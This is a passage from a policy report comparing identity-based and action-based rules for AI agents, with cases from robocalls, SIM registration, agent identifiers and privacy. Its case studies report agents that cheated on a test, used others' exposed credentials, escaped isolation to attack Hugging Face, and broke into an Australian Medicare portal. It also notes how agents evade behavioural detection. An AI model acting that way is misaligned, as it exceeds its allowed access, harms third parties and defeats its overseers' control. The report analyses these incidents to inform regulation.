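These trends don't isolate the effect of caller verification. The largest drop came in 2020, before the deadline, when the pandemic closed call centres. After that, carriers began signing calls at about the same time as they started filing in the database and blocking more traffic, while fraudsters sent more texts. Robocalls might also have increased much faster without the rules. Comparing small carriers, which had later deadlines, with the others might not isolate the effect either, because robocallers could move to the carriers that weren't yet signing calls.

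### New duties to know the caller and the carrier

The FCC has responded to false attestations mostly by proposing more identity checks. In October 2025 it proposed that when carriers show customers that a call has an A, they should also have to show the caller's verified identity, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025). The heating firm's customers would then see its name as well as a tick. But if carriers keep assigning A's as carelessly as Lingo did, a fraudster's invented company name could appear next to the same tick.

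In December 2025 the FCC (2025) adopted a rule requiring internet phone companies that obtain numbers directly from the national pool to certify that they comply with its robocall rules. The following April it asked for comments on how carriers should identify new and renewing customers, and how often they should check again.

The FCC's May 2026 proposal focuses on how carriers deal with each other. Before accepting calls from another carrier, a company would have to collect the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of that carrier, proof of a real business address, and information about any recent investigations of its owners and managers. The company would also have to monitor the traffic and cut off a carrier that is likely to be a source of illegal calls. Failing to do so could cost $2,500 per call, and a false attestation could cost $1,000.

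A good practical argument for checking carriers more strictly than callers is that there are far fewer of them. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024 but fewer than 11,000 carriers in the database in April 2026. The conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Competitors had often dealt with such carriers for years and continued to do so because they earn money from the traffic. This clearly meets Kraakman's second condition for making someone a gatekeeper, that private incentives are too weak.

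These proposals don't distinguish AI callers from human ones. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose when they use an AI-generated voice, but in its May 2026 proposal it set aside the rules on artificial voices as irrelevant. An AI agent with a properly assigned number would get an A, just as a human caller would.

### Registering the senders of texts

American carriers have built a register for business texts, though no law requires one. A company that sends texts from an ordinary ten-digit number must register itself and each "campaign" with The Campaign Registry, a private company. For each campaign, the sender describes what it will send and supplies sample messages. Since 2023, the services that deliver these texts have blocked unregistered senders.

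Registering a campaign ties the sender's identity to one kind of act. If the heating firm had registered a campaign for appointment reminders and its agent started texting special offers, a carrier that knew who the sender was could still suspend the campaign.

Singapore regulates the sender names, such as a bank's, that texts can display in place of a number. Since January 2023 organisations have had to register these names, and phones show texts from unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". The government reported that text scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, after it had launched a voluntary version of the register.

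That comparison probably overstates the register's effect. Texts impersonating the bank OCBC had tricked hundreds of customers in December 2021, so the starting point was unusually high. Banks also stopped putting clickable links in their texts in early 2022. Total scam reports in Singapore then rose from about 31,700 in 2022 to 46,600 in 2023, with many of the new cases starting on messaging apps and social media. The register may well have made texts safer while fraudsters moved to other channels.

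### Registering SIM cards

Many countries go further and require everyone to prove their identity when buying a SIM card, the chip that connects a mobile phone to a network. GSMA counted 157 governments with such a requirement in 2021. Supporters usually promise that criminals will stop using phones once the police can look up who owns a number.

Mexico introduced a register of mobile phone users in 2009 to fight kidnapping and extortion, which gangs often conducted by phone. Users could register by text message with little proof of identity, and some gave the name of the president, Felipe Calderón. Reports of extortion rose, copies of the data reportedly went on sale, and legislators abolished the register after about three years. A second law, passed in 2021, would have added biometric data such as fingerprints, but the Supreme Court struck it down the next year. In January 2026, Mexico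 began a third attempt, which requires phone companies to link every mobile number to an identified person.

The Philippines passed its SIM registration law in October 2022, after a flood of scam texts that addressed people by name. By the final deadline in July 2023, users had registered about 114 million of roughly 168 million SIM cards, and phone companies deactivated the rest. Officials said scam texts declined at first. But in September 2023, investigators told the Senate they had registered a SIM card using an identity document with a picture of a monkey. Police also found large stocks of registered cards when they raided scam centres. Other fraudsters switched to messaging apps or to portable transmitters that imitate a phone mast and send texts to every phone nearby without using a SIM card or a carrier.

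In 2016 the GSMA reported that it had found no empirical evidence that compulsory SIM registration directly reduces crime. Its members have to pay for the checks, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but governments have published little that contradicts it. Most of the evidence on either side compares crime before and after a law. Extortion in Mexico could have risen because of the drug war, regardless of SIM registration, and Filipinos may have reported more scams because the new law made them more aware of the problem.

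A better study would use the dates on which different phone companies switched off unregistered SIM cards, and count only crimes committed by phone. It would also measure how often the register led police to the offender rather than to someone whose name the offender had used. Without such figures, we can't tell whether registration helped detectives in many cases even where crime didn't fall, or mostly led them to the wrong person.

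A SIM register would hardly affect the heating firm's agent, which calls through an internet service. The service needs a phone number but no SIM card, so only the company that rents out the number can ask who the customer is.

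## Who gets caught: enforcement and evasion

Even a complete register of SIM cards can lead the police to the wrong person if a fraudster registered a card in someone else's name. A bank can miss a theft by card even if it checks every transfer. A simple model makes these failures easier to compare by separating what has to go right under each kind of rule.

### A threat and a barrier

An identity-based rule works mainly as a threat. It helps an authority find the person behind a harmful act and make them pay, and it deters that person when

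*d* × *a* × *s* > *g*.

An action-based rule works mainly as a barrier at the point of effect. If all harmful acts do equal damage, the share of harm it prevents is

*k* × *b*.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Probability that someone detects the harm | The supplier complains that nobody has paid it |
| *a* | Probability that an authority then attributes the harm to the person responsible | The police trace the receiving account to the fraudster |
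| *s* | Collectable sanction, meaning what the authority can actually make that person pay | The fine, or the fraudster's assets if they are smaller |
| *g* | What that person gains from the harm | 4,000 euros |
| *k* | Share of harmful acts that pass a checkpoint | The share of such payments that go through a bank with a check |
| *b* | Share of those acts that the checkpoint stops | The share in which the bank notices the wrong account |

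A thief gains the stolen money, while a deployer whose agent makes a mistake gains whatever it saved by skipping precautions that would have prevented the mistake.

The first formula adapts the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, imagined a party who chooses how much money *x* to spend on care. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If the party is liable for accidents, it tries to minimise

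*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *h* is the harm an accident would do, *y* is everything the party owns, and *q* is the chance that the victim sues. A party that might never face a lawsuit, or that owns less than the harm, spends too little on care. For AI agents it is useful to split *q* into detection and attribution, because a victim may notice that 4,000 euros are missing without knowing whose agent took them. The sanction *s* corresponds to min(*h*, *y*), since a court can't collect more than the party has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined this limit in more detail.

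The alternative in the 1983 model is a safety standard that everyone must meet before they act. A low *q* or *y* doesn't weaken it, but the regulator can't see how dangerous each party is, so the standard is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally best, but liability adds nothing if *q* or *y* is low enough. The comparison with rules for agents isn't exact, because a licence also sets standards in advance. But liability clearly wouldn't reach a thief abroad who has no assets and uses a throwaway agent.

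*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) also considers who knows more about the risk and how much liability and regulation each cost to run. A deployer probably knows better than a bank how often its agent misreads invoices, which is a reason to make the deployer pay for mistakes. But the bank knows better which account the supplier has used for the past five years.

#### Why a bigger fine may not help

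A government could try to compensate for weak detection with larger fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the standard formula for the fine as *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm and *p* is the share of offenders the authority catches. This makes the expected fine equal to the harm. For a theft of 4,000 euros that the police solve half the time, the fine would be 8,000 euros. If they solved only one such theft in 250, it would be a million euros, which few thieves could pay.

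Punishing the wrong person also weakens deterrence. Suppose the authority wrongly clears a guilty suspect with probability ε₁ and wrongly punishes an innocent one with probability ε₂. With a fine *f*, Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning implies that the law deters only people whose gain is below

(1 − ε₁ − ε₂) × *p* × *f*.

The second error matters because someone who may be fined even if they obey the law has less to lose by breaking it. If *p* is 0.5 and the fine is 10,000 euros, a perfectly accurate authority deters thefts of up to 5,000 euros. With an error rate of 20% in each direction, it deters thefts of only up to 3,000 euros. A stolen credential can cause both errors by hiding the thief and implicating its owner.

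#### When to step in

The law can prevent an act, punish it, or wait and punish any harm it causes. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, illustrates the choice with a reservoir. If it is hard to catch people who pollute the water, a fence may be better than a fine. But prevention can also be far too expensive, like putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving. A bank's check on payments is more like the fence, since every transfer already goes through the bank's systems.

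A registration requirement lets regulators fine people for running unregistered agents before those agents do any harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm deters this person only if they own at least 500, while a certain penalty for the act itself deters them if they own 50. A modest fine for not registering could therefore deter people who could never pay for the damage their agents might do. But the fine has to be nearly certain, so someone must detect the unregistered agent before it causes harm.

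### Two sets of 1,000 harmful acts

The better rule depends heavily on who is causing the harm. Consider two sets of 1,000 harmful acts, each of which costs a victim 4,000 euros. The numbers here and below are invented. In the first set, registered agents commit 900 of the acts, either by mistake or because someone hijacks them with a forged invoice, and people who avoid registration commit the other 100. In the second set, the proportions are reversed.

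For the registered agents, let *d* be 0.8, *a* be 0.9 and *s* be 4,000 euros. The expected sanction is then 2,880 euros. Suppose precautions prevent 70% of harmful acts and cost the deployers 1,000 euros for each act prevented. The deployers will pay for them because this is less than the expected sanction.

For the people who avoid registration, *d* is still 0.8, but *a* is only 0.02 and *s* is 1,000 euros. Their expected sanction is 16 euros, against a gain of 4,000 euros, so the identity-based rule deters none of them.

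The action-based rule is a check at the banks. It covers 80% of the registered agents' harmful acts and stops 60% of those, which prevents 48% of the harm. The evaders look for routes without a check and disguise what they are doing, so the check covers only 60% of their harmful acts and stops 50% of those, which prevents 30% of the harm.

| Harmful acts prevented, out of 1,000 | Mostly registered agents | Mostly evaders |
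|---|---|---|
| Identity-based rule alone | 630 | 70 |
| Action-based rule alone | 462 | 318 |
| Both | 790 | 354 |
| Identity-based rule, and banks recognise and refuse 15% of unregistered agents | 639 | 151 |
| Identity-based rule, and banks recognise and refuse 90% of unregistered agents | 684 | 556 |

The identity-based rule prevents more harm in the first set and far less in the second. Using both is better than either alone, but in the second set nearly all the benefit comes from the check. (The calculation assumes that the check stops the same share of the acts that remain after the deployers have taken precautions.)

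The result for the first set depends on deployers knowing how to prevent the harm. A penalty can make them try harder, but it won't help where no defence has been invented, and prompt injection is hard to prevent. If precautions stopped only 40% of the acts, the identity-based rule would prevent 360 of them, fewer than the check at the banks would.

In the last two rows, relying parties refuse unregistered agents, so the register also acts as a barrier. It prevents a share *k* × *u* of the evaders' harm, where *u* is the share of unregistered agents that the banks recognise. With *k* at 0.6, the identity-based rule overtakes the action-based one in the second set once *u* exceeds about 46%.

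Refusal doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because it is properly registered, and some evaders will respond by registering under someone else's name. If half of those whom the banks refuse at the 90% level come back with a bought credential, the number of prevented acts falls from 556 to 313, slightly fewer than the check prevents. The case for compulsory registration therefore depends on how many undeclared agents a relying party can recognise and how hard it is to get a false registration, both of which can be measured.

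### Ways around identification

A person can download an open-weight model and run an agent on their own computer. There is then no deployer to issue an ID, keep records or lose a licence. The law could require the person to register, but an authority would have to find them to enforce it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon be about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so people with powerful agents will probably also be able to avoid regulation this way.

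Using someone else's credential is easier than hosting a model, and it leaves investigators with a false lead. How much the rule still deters people depends on what the credential costs and how long it lasts. If a bought account costs 300 euros and lasts for ten thefts, it adds 30 euros to the cost of each, which won't deter anyone stealing 4,000 euros. But if a spammer earns one cent per message and the account lasts for 10,000 messages, it brings in only 100 euros, less than its price. Making identities expensive is a much better defence against spam than against invoice fraud.

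A foreign operator may not need to hide, because the police can know who sent the agent and still collect nothing if the operator's country won't cooperate (*s* is zero). A government can instead pressure a domestic gatekeeper, as the American phone regulator does when it cuts off a carrier that brings illegal calls into the country. This works without catching the caller, but it also affects the carrier's honest customers.

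Honest people will probably evade identification most often by letting an agent log in as them, and many won't know they are evading anything. Warner's AI AGENT Act leaves this route open.

### Ways around a check

A person who wants to avoid a check looks for a route without one, which lowers *k*. If banks start comparing account names on transfers, a fraudster can ask for a card payment instead. The banks might then report thousands of blocked transfers while total losses hardly change. To find out whether a check works, a regulator needs to count losses on all routes, including those without the check.

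Splitting an act into smaller ones lowers *b*. A limit on the total helps only if false identities are expensive, because someone who buys ten accounts can also split the payments among them.

The two kinds of evasion differ in how long they last. Someone who runs an anonymous agent is protected for every act until someone links the agent to them, while a person who finds an unguarded route can use it only until the bank closes it. The bank may notice the losses long before anyone knows who is responsible. But it has to keep finding new routes, and criminals can share the ones they discover.

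### How many agents identify themselves

Few AI agents make it easy for websites to recognise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only seven publish both a stable name and the network addresses they use, which together let a website check an agent's identity. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Most of the 30 don't tell users or third parties by default that they are AI, and companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to the customer. The index counts products, not visits, so the share of agent traffic that identifies itself could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

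Websites can try to recognise AI agents by their behaviour. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and writing in a forum. They ran seven AI browsing agents through the tasks about 1,000 times each and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. Technical details of the browser often didn't distinguish one agent from another, partly because several agents use the same ordinary browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students and from one another almost perfectly.

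The researchers' system caught all seven agents, but Cloudflare's existing bot detection, which protects a large share of popular websites, caught only one. One in seven is close to the pessimistic 15% in the example above.

Wang and colleagues' near-perfect score probably overstates how well their system would work on real websites, because they trained and tested it on the same agents doing the same tasks. When the instructions for the forum task asked for keystrokes, Anthropic's agent, Claude for Chrome, typed the text instead of filling it in all at once. One sentence of instructions can therefore remove a behaviour that gives an agent away. The researchers also expect that future agents may act more like humans.

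Even a small error rate matters when most visitors are human. Suppose a bank has a million human visits a day and 1,000 visits from undeclared agents. If a detector catches every agent but wrongly flags one human visit in 1,000, half of the flagged visits will be human. The bank could ask flagged visitors for another proof of identity, but it could hardly lock them all out.

An agent's behaviour can also reveal which product visited a site without revealing who sent it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines several layers of technical evidence to attribute web agents. If the police knew that a thief had used a popular browsing agent, they could ask its deployer for the customer's name, but they would have nobody to ask if the thief hosted the agent at home.

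#### Honesty has a price

Agents that identify themselves often lose access as a result. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray visited 4,705 popular websites in October 2026 with a program that changed only the name it gave. Under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches pages for users, 21% of the sites refused the program but served it when it gave its name as Chrome. Only 5.7% refused it under the name of an unknown research bot. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the program gave its name as Chrome.

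This gives honest developers a reason to let their agents pose as humans, when a registration scheme needs agents to identify themselves. But most of the sites seem to refuse an agent only because it hasn't proven its name. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real page-fetching service, which sites can verify by its published network addresses, to open 180 pages that their imitation of it had been refused. The real service retrieved 77% of the pages and declined to fetch another 14%. The sites blocked only 2%.

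Many popular sites already refuse agents that can't prove who they are, though no law requires it. This shuts out honest agents from small developers but lets in dishonest ones that claim to be browsers. Chen and colleagues favour signed requests, which would let a small developer prove its identity without owning a block of network addresses. Their program only read pages, and sites may respond differently to an agent that logs in and buys something.

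### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused two incidents in 2026 that test these ideas on a known, wealthy company. In the first, the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says they ran mainly on a research model that it didn't intend to release, and had fewer safeguards than its public products. Nobody had told them to attack another company. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and they used other people's login credentials they had found exposed online.

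Hugging Face, the target, detected the attack fairly well. It caught and contained the attack and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack when it announced it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In terms of the model, *d* was high, but *a* was close to zero until OpenAI came forward.

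An agent identifier would have helped only if it had reached Hugging Face. The agents had no reason to present one, and the credentials they used pointed to other people. OpenAI hadn't meant them to have internet access, so it had no reason to give them an identity for dealing with outsiders. A label that OpenAI's network attached to all outgoing traffic might have been more useful, though the agents had already got past other controls there. If it had worked, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI several days earlier. The agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, so an earlier call might have prevented some of that damage too.

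A licence for agents that serve customers wouldn't have covered an internal test, but one that covered testing could have required better isolation and prompt reports of any escape. OpenAI already had isolation and believed it worked. An internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp how serious the problem was. An outside inspector might have asked about the escape in June if the team had reported it. The threat of losing a licence would also have given a large company a strong reason to make sure such warnings reached the people in charge.

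At Hugging Face, a check for only known kinds of attack would probably have missed some of the attack, because the agents found flaws that were new to the defenders. A more general measure, limiting each account and server to a small part of the system, might have worked better because a break-in would have exposed less, whoever was responsible. The same limits would have applied to an agent running on someone's home computer, whose owner would have been much less likely to come forward.

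### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The government said the agent hadn't accessed any personal information.

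Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show how long it took for anyone to react:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date, after reviewing old agent activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
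| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

(The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, first gave the date of the breach as 18 July.)

No Australian agency had noticed the breach before OpenAI's email, so *d* was zero on the Australian side for 83 days. An identifier can't make up for that, because the server's log could have contained OpenAI's name and a valid signature all summer without anyone reading it. Requiring an ID to enter the portal probably wouldn't have kept the agent out either, because the portal was for people researching health spending, which was the agent's task.

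A licence with a reporting deadline would have helped with part of the delay. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia after recording the breach, and a three-day deadline could have saved most of that time. It wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know either. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit.

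Australia knows OpenAI was responsible, and OpenAI can pay because it is one of the richest AI companies in the world, but it isn't clear what sanction Australia could collect. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But serious offences usually require intent, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said nobody had asked the agent to break in. If the law has no penalty for an unintended breach, the sanction *s* may be close to zero. A government can change that by making companies liable for what their agents do, even when the companies didn't intend it.

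A more secure portal would have made the most difference here. Marles compared the data to something behind a fence that was not "particularly high". A portal that accepted only ordinary requests for statistics would have stopped the agent on 19 June, and a human intruder too. The review advised agencies to replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet where possible. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

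## What each kind of rule must know about people

Tracing an agent to its principal and enforcing a weekly limit on payments both require keeping records before anything goes wrong. Most of these records are about people who have done nothing wrong, including some who have never used an agent.

### What one morning's work leaves behind

Suppose the heating firm is in Germany and its agent is on an official register. By the time the agent has paid the invoice and phoned the 50 customers, several organisations hold data about the job.

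| Record | Kind of rule it serves | Who holds it | What it contains | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Identity-based | The bank | The owner's name, date of birth and address | Until five years after the account closes |
| Register entry | Identity-based | The register's operator | The owner's name and the agent's identifier | Whatever the law sets; permanently in some designs |
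| Payment record | Action-based | The bank | The supplier, amount, time and approval | As long as the customer file |
| Proof of consent | Action-based | The heating firm | 50 names and numbers, and what each customer agreed to | Five years after the firm last relies on it |
| Call record | Action-based | The phone carrier | The numbers, and the time and length of each call | Up to six months after the bill |
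| Agent's history | Either | The deployer | The owner's instructions, the invoice and what the customers said | As long as the deployer chooses, unless a law sets a period |

The bank can link this payment to every other payment from the firm's account, and the carrier can do the same with the calls. They can't easily link the payment to the calls unless both records contain the same identifier, which an agent ID shown to everyone would provide. The deployer can link everything without an ID because the agent runs on its systems.

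The register entry and the customer file are about the owner. The proof of consent is about 50 other people, who may not know that the firm uses an agent. If the law made the carrier block calls to anyone who hadn't consented, the carrier would need the proof of consent too.

### Checks on actions also watch people

A bank that inspects every payment can learn a great deal about its customers without any register of agents. It can see donations to a political party, bills from a fertility clinic and monthly transfers to a former spouse. To recognise unusual payments, it also has to build a profile of what is usual for each customer.

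A check reveals more when it needs more context. Comparing two account numbers reveals far less than reading the firm's email to confirm an order. A register of agents could reduce surveillance, because a website that can recognise agents by a signature has less reason to record how every visitor types and moves the mouse.

Some checks reveal very little. When a bank in the euro area checks a payee's name before a transfer, it sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which says whether they match. The customer learns the account holder's real name only if the name they entered nearly matches it.

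The most revealing records link acts to identities. The Consolidated Audit Trail for US share trading caused a privacy dispute because it records every order and which customer placed it.

### A different identifier for each relying party

An authority can hold a principal responsible without every shop knowing who the principal is. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose doing this with pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which participants discussed at an August workshop on infrastructure for agents. Such an identifier is a code that stands for a person without naming them, and each relying party gets a different code for the same person. For the heating firm, it could work like this:

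1. The owner proves their identity to a registry, which links the owner to the agent.
2. The registry creates one identifier for the pump shop and another for the phone carrier.
3. The agent presents the shop's identifier when it orders a pump, with the registry's signature. The shop now knows that a real person or company is responsible for the agent, but not which one.
4. The agent presents the same identifier on its next visit, so the shop can count its orders or block it.
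5. If the shop and the carrier compare their lists, they find no match.
6. If the agent causes harm, the victim goes to court with the identifier, and the court orders the disclosure of the owner's name.

Hadfield and colleagues don't prescribe a formula, but a registry could compute each identifier as

*ID* = *F*(*k*, *p*, *r*),

where *p* is the principal, *r* is the relying party and *k* is a secret that only the registry knows. The function *F* scrambles these inputs so thoroughly that nobody without *k* can work backwards from the result. The same inputs always give the same identifier, which is why the shop recognises the agent, while a different *r* gives an unrelated one.

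Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner. Because a central registry could expose sensitive data, they suggest that a neutral third party hold the most sensitive parts and release them only through a legal process. That third party would still be a target for hackers, and someone would have to decide which harms justify a release.

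The design does little for the owner at the bank, which has to know its customers anyway. It also weakens what seemed the best argument from finance for identity-based rules, that they can connect scattered acts. In the fraud that combines phone calls and transfers, the carrier and the bank would see different identifiers with nothing to link them. The registry could tell them whether both belong to the same principal without giving a name, but answering such questions freely would undo the separation the identifiers are meant to create.

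### Showing one fact at a time

Those who deal with an agent sometimes need to know more than that somebody is responsible for it. Hadfield and colleagues would let an agent register a profile that lists the AI model it uses, the person or organization it acts for, and what it may do. A shop could ignore the profile, while a bank could ask for proof of the agent's authority before a large transfer.

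The agent can answer such a request through selective disclosure, which means proving one fact from a credential while hiding the others. Suppose an issuer has certified the owner's name, the firm's address and the agent's 5,000-euro limit. In one common format, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, computes a digital fingerprint of the result and signs the list of fingerprints. The agent then gives the shop the signed list and reveals only the limit and its random number. The shop computes the fingerprint of these two and checks that it is on the list. Because the shop doesn't have the other random numbers, it can't work out the hidden facts by computing fingerprints for likely names and addresses.

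The format's weakness is that the signature looks the same every time the agent uses the credential. Two shops that compare their records can recognise it, and so can the issuer if it sees one of those records. An issuer can avoid this by supplying a batch of credentials that the agent uses once each. The EU's planned digital identity wallets use formats with this weakness. EU law forbids issuers to track people through the wallets without permission, but tracking remains technically possible.

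### China's split between two agencies

China has built a national identity system for agents that hides the principal from every business the agent deals with. Its designers scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. They call the mechanism split-knowledge binding, because one government agency knows who the person is and another knows which agents that person has.

A private individual would link an agent as follows:

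1. The person opens an app from the State Information Center, which belongs to China's economic planning agency. The app sends them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police.
2. The ministry checks the person's face and identity. It tells the Center that the person is real and gives it a reference number, but not the name.
3. The Center links the number to the agent's public key and issues a credential for the agent. The credential contains neither the name nor the number.
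4. When a service demands accountability, the agent uses the credential to create a fresh proof that a verified principal is behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps it as evidence.

| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The reference number and all agents linked to it | The person's name |
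| China's internet address registry | The agent's address and public key | The name and the reference number |
| A shop or other service | The agent's identifier and what it asked for | The name and the reference number |

(For a company like the heating firm, the system uses the official business register instead, since company identities are largely public.)

To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a name. Only the authority sees both the agent and the name. A hacker who breaks into the Center gets no names, and a corrupt official at the ministry can look up names but can't link them to agents. Shops don't have the names, so they can't leak or sell them.

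If the two agencies pooled their records, they could name the person behind every agent an individual has linked. A government with authority over both could make them do so, and no technical control would block an improper request. The designers concede this. Each agency may log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs, so an inspector would struggle to detect a pattern of abuse. The system doesn't notify people when an authority identifies them.

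The Center can also block a person's agents without knowing who the person is, if an authorised agency formally requests it. The designers haven't decided which agencies may ask for this or how the person could appeal.

Services can still build a profile of an agent because its public identifier is the same everywhere, unlike the identifiers Hadfield and colleagues propose. A fraudster can also pay someone else to pass the face check. That person could then link any number of agents without another check, and the police would find the person who was paid instead of the fraudster.

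A cryptographic alternative would divide the power to unmask among, say, five bodies and require at least three to cooperate. Two corrupt bodies could not unmask anyone by themselves, even if ordered to. The designers accept that this would resist abuse better, but say it would mean rebuilding the national identity service. The protection would also depend on the five bodies being independent, because a government that appointed and controlled them all could still get three to agree.

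Linking an agent to a person is voluntary under current law, though people may have little choice if enough services require proof of the link. The designers include people from the organisations that run the system, and outsiders can't inspect it. Before the launch, the designers had no figures on how often authorities uncover anyone's identity, so there is no evidence yet of how the safeguards work in practice.

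### From the agent to its user

Flanagan worries that information meant to establish trust in an agent could identify its user. An agent can reveal more than a browser does because it carries the user's instructions. An airline learns little from one visitor looking at flights on its website, but an agent might tell it that the customer has a particular medical condition, can't spend more than a certain amount and needs to reach a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can match their records on a common identifier, they can reconstruct much of a person's life.

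Pairwise identifiers give an agent a different code for each service, so services can't link their records simply by comparing codes. Selective disclosure lets the agent show that it may spend 300 euros on a flight without saying why. But neither helps if the request itself reveals who the user is. An agent that orders boiler parts to the heating firm's address has identified the firm, whatever code it uses. An agent booking a flight could reveal less by making an ordinary search and choosing from the results itself, without sharing its instructions.

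A more serious charge is that agent IDs could become a tool of mass control. An issuer that also certifies agents as safe may want to see each agent's instructions and the information it holds. For a personal agent, that could include its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. The issuer may well be the government, and most people don't live in liberal democracies. Critics who make this argument would require IDs for agents run by companies and governments, and leave personal agents alone unless a court orders disclosure.

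Some of this danger comes from what the issuer collects. An ID that shows only that someone is responsible doesn't require the issuer to read anything, and a registry that never receives a person's medical questions can't hand them over. Certifying the agent's safety is much more intrusive, and a government could later require it for an ID that began as a simple code. A careful design can protect people from shops, hackers and a single dishonest official, but not from a government that controls every keeper of the records and faces no independent court.

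Exempting personal agents would protect the people with most to lose, but a private individual can also use an agent to run phone scams. Estonia's draft law instead starts with private individuals, though its register is optional. It may be better to require IDs based on what an agent does. An agent that moves other people's money could need one even if it belongs to a private person, while an agent that looks up symptoms wouldn't.

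Even without agent IDs, governments could monitor people through their banks and phone carriers. A ban on payments to an opposition newspaper would be an action-based rule, and a bank could enforce it without knowing whether a human or an agent had entered the payment.

### South Korea's real-name rule

A South Korean law that took effect in 2007 required big websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. According to Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, politicians of both main parties backed the law after a series of celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments.

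Under the rule, users typically entered their name and resident registration number (the national ID number), and a credit-rating company confirmed that the two matched. Users could then post under a nickname, because the rule didn't require websites to display anyone's name. The rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors a day.

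#### The effect on abuse

The law seems to have reduced abuse somewhat, but not everywhere. For *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) collected over 2 million posts from a political forum where people used nicknames, and fewer from a newspaper's forum that already showed real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions. After the law took effect, the share of aggressive posts fell on the political forum but not on the newspaper's. This supports the view that the law caused the fall, since it changed little for people already using their names. The improvement came from frequent posters, and occasional users hardly changed.

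A study published by Seoul National University (2010) found less abuse in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. People also wrote less and deleted more, whereas Cho and Kim found no effect on participation. Poynter (2012) cites a study by the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator in charge of the rule, which found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Measuring abuse by searching for fixed words could also exaggerate the improvement if people learned to misspell their insults.

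A later Chinese rule is another reason to expect little. Li and Hui studied over 1.9 million posts made on three Chinese forums around June 2017, when China began linking accounts to real identities. Piracy fell very briefly and then rose above its earlier level.

#### The data breach

In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million accounts at the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of some 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) lists Cyworld among the services subject to the real-name rule.

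Cho and Kim note that most large Korean websites were already checking identities at sign-up before 2007, so the rule was not the only reason the companies had such data. But the rule made it harder for a site to stop collecting the data. It also required sites to keep proof of a user's identity until six months after a post came down, which meant keeping it indefinitely if the post was never removed.

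#### Why the court struck the rule down

On 23 August 2012 all eight judges who heard the case found the rule unconstitutional. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* accepted that fighting abuse was a legitimate aim and that identification could serve it. The judges also rejected the claim that the rule was censorship, because it didn't depend on what people wrote. They objected to it for other reasons:

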